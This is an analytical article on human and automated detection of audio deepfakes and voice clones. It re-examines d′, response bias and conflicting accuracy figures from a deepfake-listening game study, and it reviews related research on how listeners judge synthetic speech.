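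The new detector combines two networks. Wav2Vec 2.0 learned general features of speech from a large amount of unlabelled audio, and AASIST uses those features to detect signs of a fake across frequency and time. The detector was right on 83.7% of clips from autoregressive models and 84.7% of clips from diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Müller and Choong write in their abstract that its accuracy stayed above 94.5% "across all conditions", but both of these scores are lower. Their web page describes 94.5% as the overall accuracy.

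Autoregressive speech was therefore harder than average for both people and the detector, which somewhat supports the idea that they share weaknesses. The detector still beat people on it by about 18 points, whereas in the first run both people and RawNet2 did little better than chance on the hardest fakes.

As in 2022, averages for each type of system can't show whether people and the detector misjudged the same clips. If their errors on speech from autoregressive systems were unrelated, players would have caught about two thirds of the fakes the detector missed.

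The released data could show whether players and the detector tend to miss the same fakes, because each row gives both answers. Müller and Choong published the data as *human perception audio deepfake 2026* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The first 100 rows contain 75 fakes, of which players missed 32 and the detector missed seven. Players also missed four of those seven, compared with three expected by chance. Seven misses are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but the same count over all 35,532 rows would be a good test.

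### The conflicting figures for the first detector

Müller and Choong report that the detector scored 95.5% in the first run and people scored 72.8%. But Müller, Pizzi and Williams had concluded from the same sample that the two performed similarly.

The 95.5% score most likely comes from a detector that could still use silence as a shortcut. Müller and colleagues reported 95% for that case in 2022. They based their conclusion about similarity on RawNet2 with the silence removed, which could hardly have scored 95.5% because it was right on only 50 to 60% of clips from A10 and A12, and the game played those often.

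A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose players recognised 55% of the fakes from A10 and A12, nearly all of those from the three easiest attacks, and 80% of the rest. These rates reproduce the players' 72.9% for all fakes and imply that A10 and A12 made up about a third of the fakes played. RawNet2 would then have been wrong in at least 6% of all rounds, even with no mistakes on other clips.

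Neither paper reconciles the figures. The released data cover only the second run, and Müller's public datasets on Hugging Face include none from the first. If the shortcut does explain the 95.5%, the first detector score in the table depends partly on a quirk of the dataset. The two scores would then not be comparable, so they could not show that detectors held steady while fakes improved.

### Whether listeners only became more suspicious

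Listeners who become more suspicious but are no better or worse at hearing flaws will call more clips of both kinds fake, so their accuracy will fall on real clips and rise on fakes. In the second run, accuracy fell on real clips but did not rise on fakes.

The sensitivity measure d′ separates these effects by setting the share of fakes called fake against the share of real clips called fake:

- First run: z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21
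- Second run: z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

Players were therefore worse at telling fake from real in the second run. If their d′ had stayed at 1.21 while they called 35.9% of real clips fake, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71.2%.

Players were also more inclined to answer "fake" than in the original game. An unbiased player with a d′ of 0.92 would be right on about 68% of both real clips and fakes. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for about five points of the 8.6-point drop in accuracy on real clips, and the change in response bias accounts for the rest.

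These figures are calculated from pooled rates, and the rule for choosing fakes lowers pooled accuracy on fakes. The size of this effect in the second run depends on how widely the 138 systems varied in difficulty. The small drop from 72.9% to 71.2% therefore does not reliably measure how much harder the average fake has become.

### Why the bias may have shifted

One possible reason for the shift is that players in the second run seem to have heard a larger share of fakes than those in the first, where real and fake clips were evenly split. In the first 100 rows of the released data, which cover ten players, only 25 clips are real. If real and fake clips were equally likely, a sample of 100 would contain 25 or fewer real clips less than once in a million times.

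If three quarters of the clips in the whole run were fake, players had good reason to answer "fake" more often, because the game showed the right answer after every round. In that case, they would have called about 62% of all clips fake, compared with 50% in the first run. The high share of fakes could explain the shift in bias even if players trusted real speech outside the game as much as before. It would not directly explain the fall in d′, which doesn't depend on the mix of real and fake clips.

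The real clips also changed. The first run used clean recordings made in a room with little echo. The second used clips from several collections, including ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild, which has recordings of public figures from the internet. Listeners could mistake background noise and compression in such recordings for flaws in synthetic speech, which would lower their accuracy on real clips even if they were no more suspicious than before.

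Another source was LJSpeech, a collection of recordings of one woman reading aloud. In the first 100 rows, ten of the 25 real clips are recordings of her, and 12 of the 75 fakes come from systems trained on her voice. Players who had just learned that several clips of her voice were fake might well have suspected the real ones.

### Practice, players and the detector's training

Players in the second run averaged 20 rounds each, compared with 32 in the first. Accuracy in the first run rose with practice before levelling off, so playing fewer rounds may have lowered accuracy in the second. Averaged over real clips and fakes, accuracy fell by about five points between the runs. If people learned at the same rate in both, the difference in practice could explain at most about two of those points.

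Both runs used volunteers, and some people may have played in both. The second sample skews young, according to the data card on Hugging Face. Müller and Choong recorded age, IT skill and native language again but left them out of the released data to protect players' identities. Other researchers therefore can't use the data to check whether younger people and native speakers still do better, as they did in 2022, or whether IT experience still makes no difference.

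These differences are too small to explain the detector's lead over people, but that lead may not hold for other material. Müller and Choong trained the detector partly on internal data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 138 systems were new to it. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, whose voices were among those tested. Others can use the public judgments to recalculate the human results, but not to determine how the detector would do on systems missing from its training data.

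### Voice clones and doubts about real speech

Two earlier studies of voice clones, which copy a particular person's voice, also found that people were poor at telling them from real speech. In one, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from short samples. They asked 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. Listeners were right on 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. In the second run of the game, d′ for commercial services was similar, at about 0.65.

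Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. All listeners correctly identified six of the real recordings, five of them unscripted. These had background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". But Barrington and colleagues found no sign that background noise was generally a reliable clue. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that any of the voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real speakers with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only 11% of the time. A clone can therefore pass as a particular person even to listeners who are good at telling similar voices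 apart.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues offer another explanation for the fall in accuracy on real clips in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). They played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners on the same day. One group also heard 40 generic AI voices, which copied no particular person, and the other heard 40 clones of the human speakers.

| Clips heard together | Real clips called human | AI clips called human | d′ |
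|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech and generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | 1.30 |
| Real speech and clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |

Listeners were 19 percentage points less likely to recognise the same human recordings as human when the other voices were clones than when they were generic AI voices. Both groups took part on the same day, so a general loss of trust in speech can't explain the difference. Lavan and colleagues suggest that generic AI voices make real ones sound more human by contrast, while convincing clones make listeners doubt their own judgement. A third group of 50 heard all three kinds of voice and called 72% of the real clips human, a rate between those of the other two groups.

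The 8.6-point fall in the game could be the same effect, since its fakes also became more convincing between the two runs. Playing the first run's clips to new players would help distinguish this effect from a fall in trust. If the new players recognised fewer of the real recordings than the original players did, that would be much better evidence that trust had fallen.

In Lavan and colleagues' first two experiments, listeners knew that some voices were AI-generated but still leaned towards answering "human", as Warren and colleagues' participants had. Convincing synthetic speech therefore does not always make listeners more suspicious. The greater suspicion in the game may depend on its feedback or its mix of clips.

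### What context and distraction change

All these listeners were concentrating on whether a voice was real. People who receive a call or scroll through social media have other things to attend to, but they have information about where the speech came from. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that most had tested participants who focused only on detecting fakes.

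They then tested 30 people with real and cloned voices of four newsreaders. In one experiment, participants did a simple memory task while listening, comparing each item with the one before. This did not generally make them worse at recognising fakes. In the other, they watched related news footage without the newsreader, and their accuracy improved. The reason is unclear, since there were no lip movements to check. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the memory task, and the task was too light to show much about how people would perform under the pressure of an urgent phone call.

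Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether context affects what listeners believe. They asked 47 people to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark any parts of a clip that sounded artificial. Some clips were real, some were wholly synthetic, and some had synthetic sections spliced into real speech. The researchers varied three cues:

- The instructions presented the speech either as promising new technology or as the work of someone attacking the platform.
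- Pleasant or unpleasant pictures appeared before the clips.
- A label gave the audio a trusted source, or there was no label.

None of these cues had a clear overall effect on accuracy, although they changed how long people spent on each clip and how often they revised their marks. However, 47 participants are too few to rule out modest effects. The instructions also told everyone to look for artificial speech, so even participants given a reassuring label had reason to be wary.

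Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that participants detected wholly synthetic speech at below-chance levels. But the researchers scored each clip in windows of a fifth of a second, so a participant who correctly suspected a synthetic clip and marked only one odd word would have been scored as wrong on most of it. Participants' ratings of the voices, including how mechanical they sounded, differed between real and synthetic clips, so they may have heard a difference that they didn't mark.

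*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) places human and synthetic voices in realistic scam scripts and varies how the words are spoken. This is closer to the situation a phone fraud victim faces than the short, neutral sentences in most listening tests. Because a scam call includes a story and a request, the listener can also judge whether the request makes sense, which players of the game could not do.
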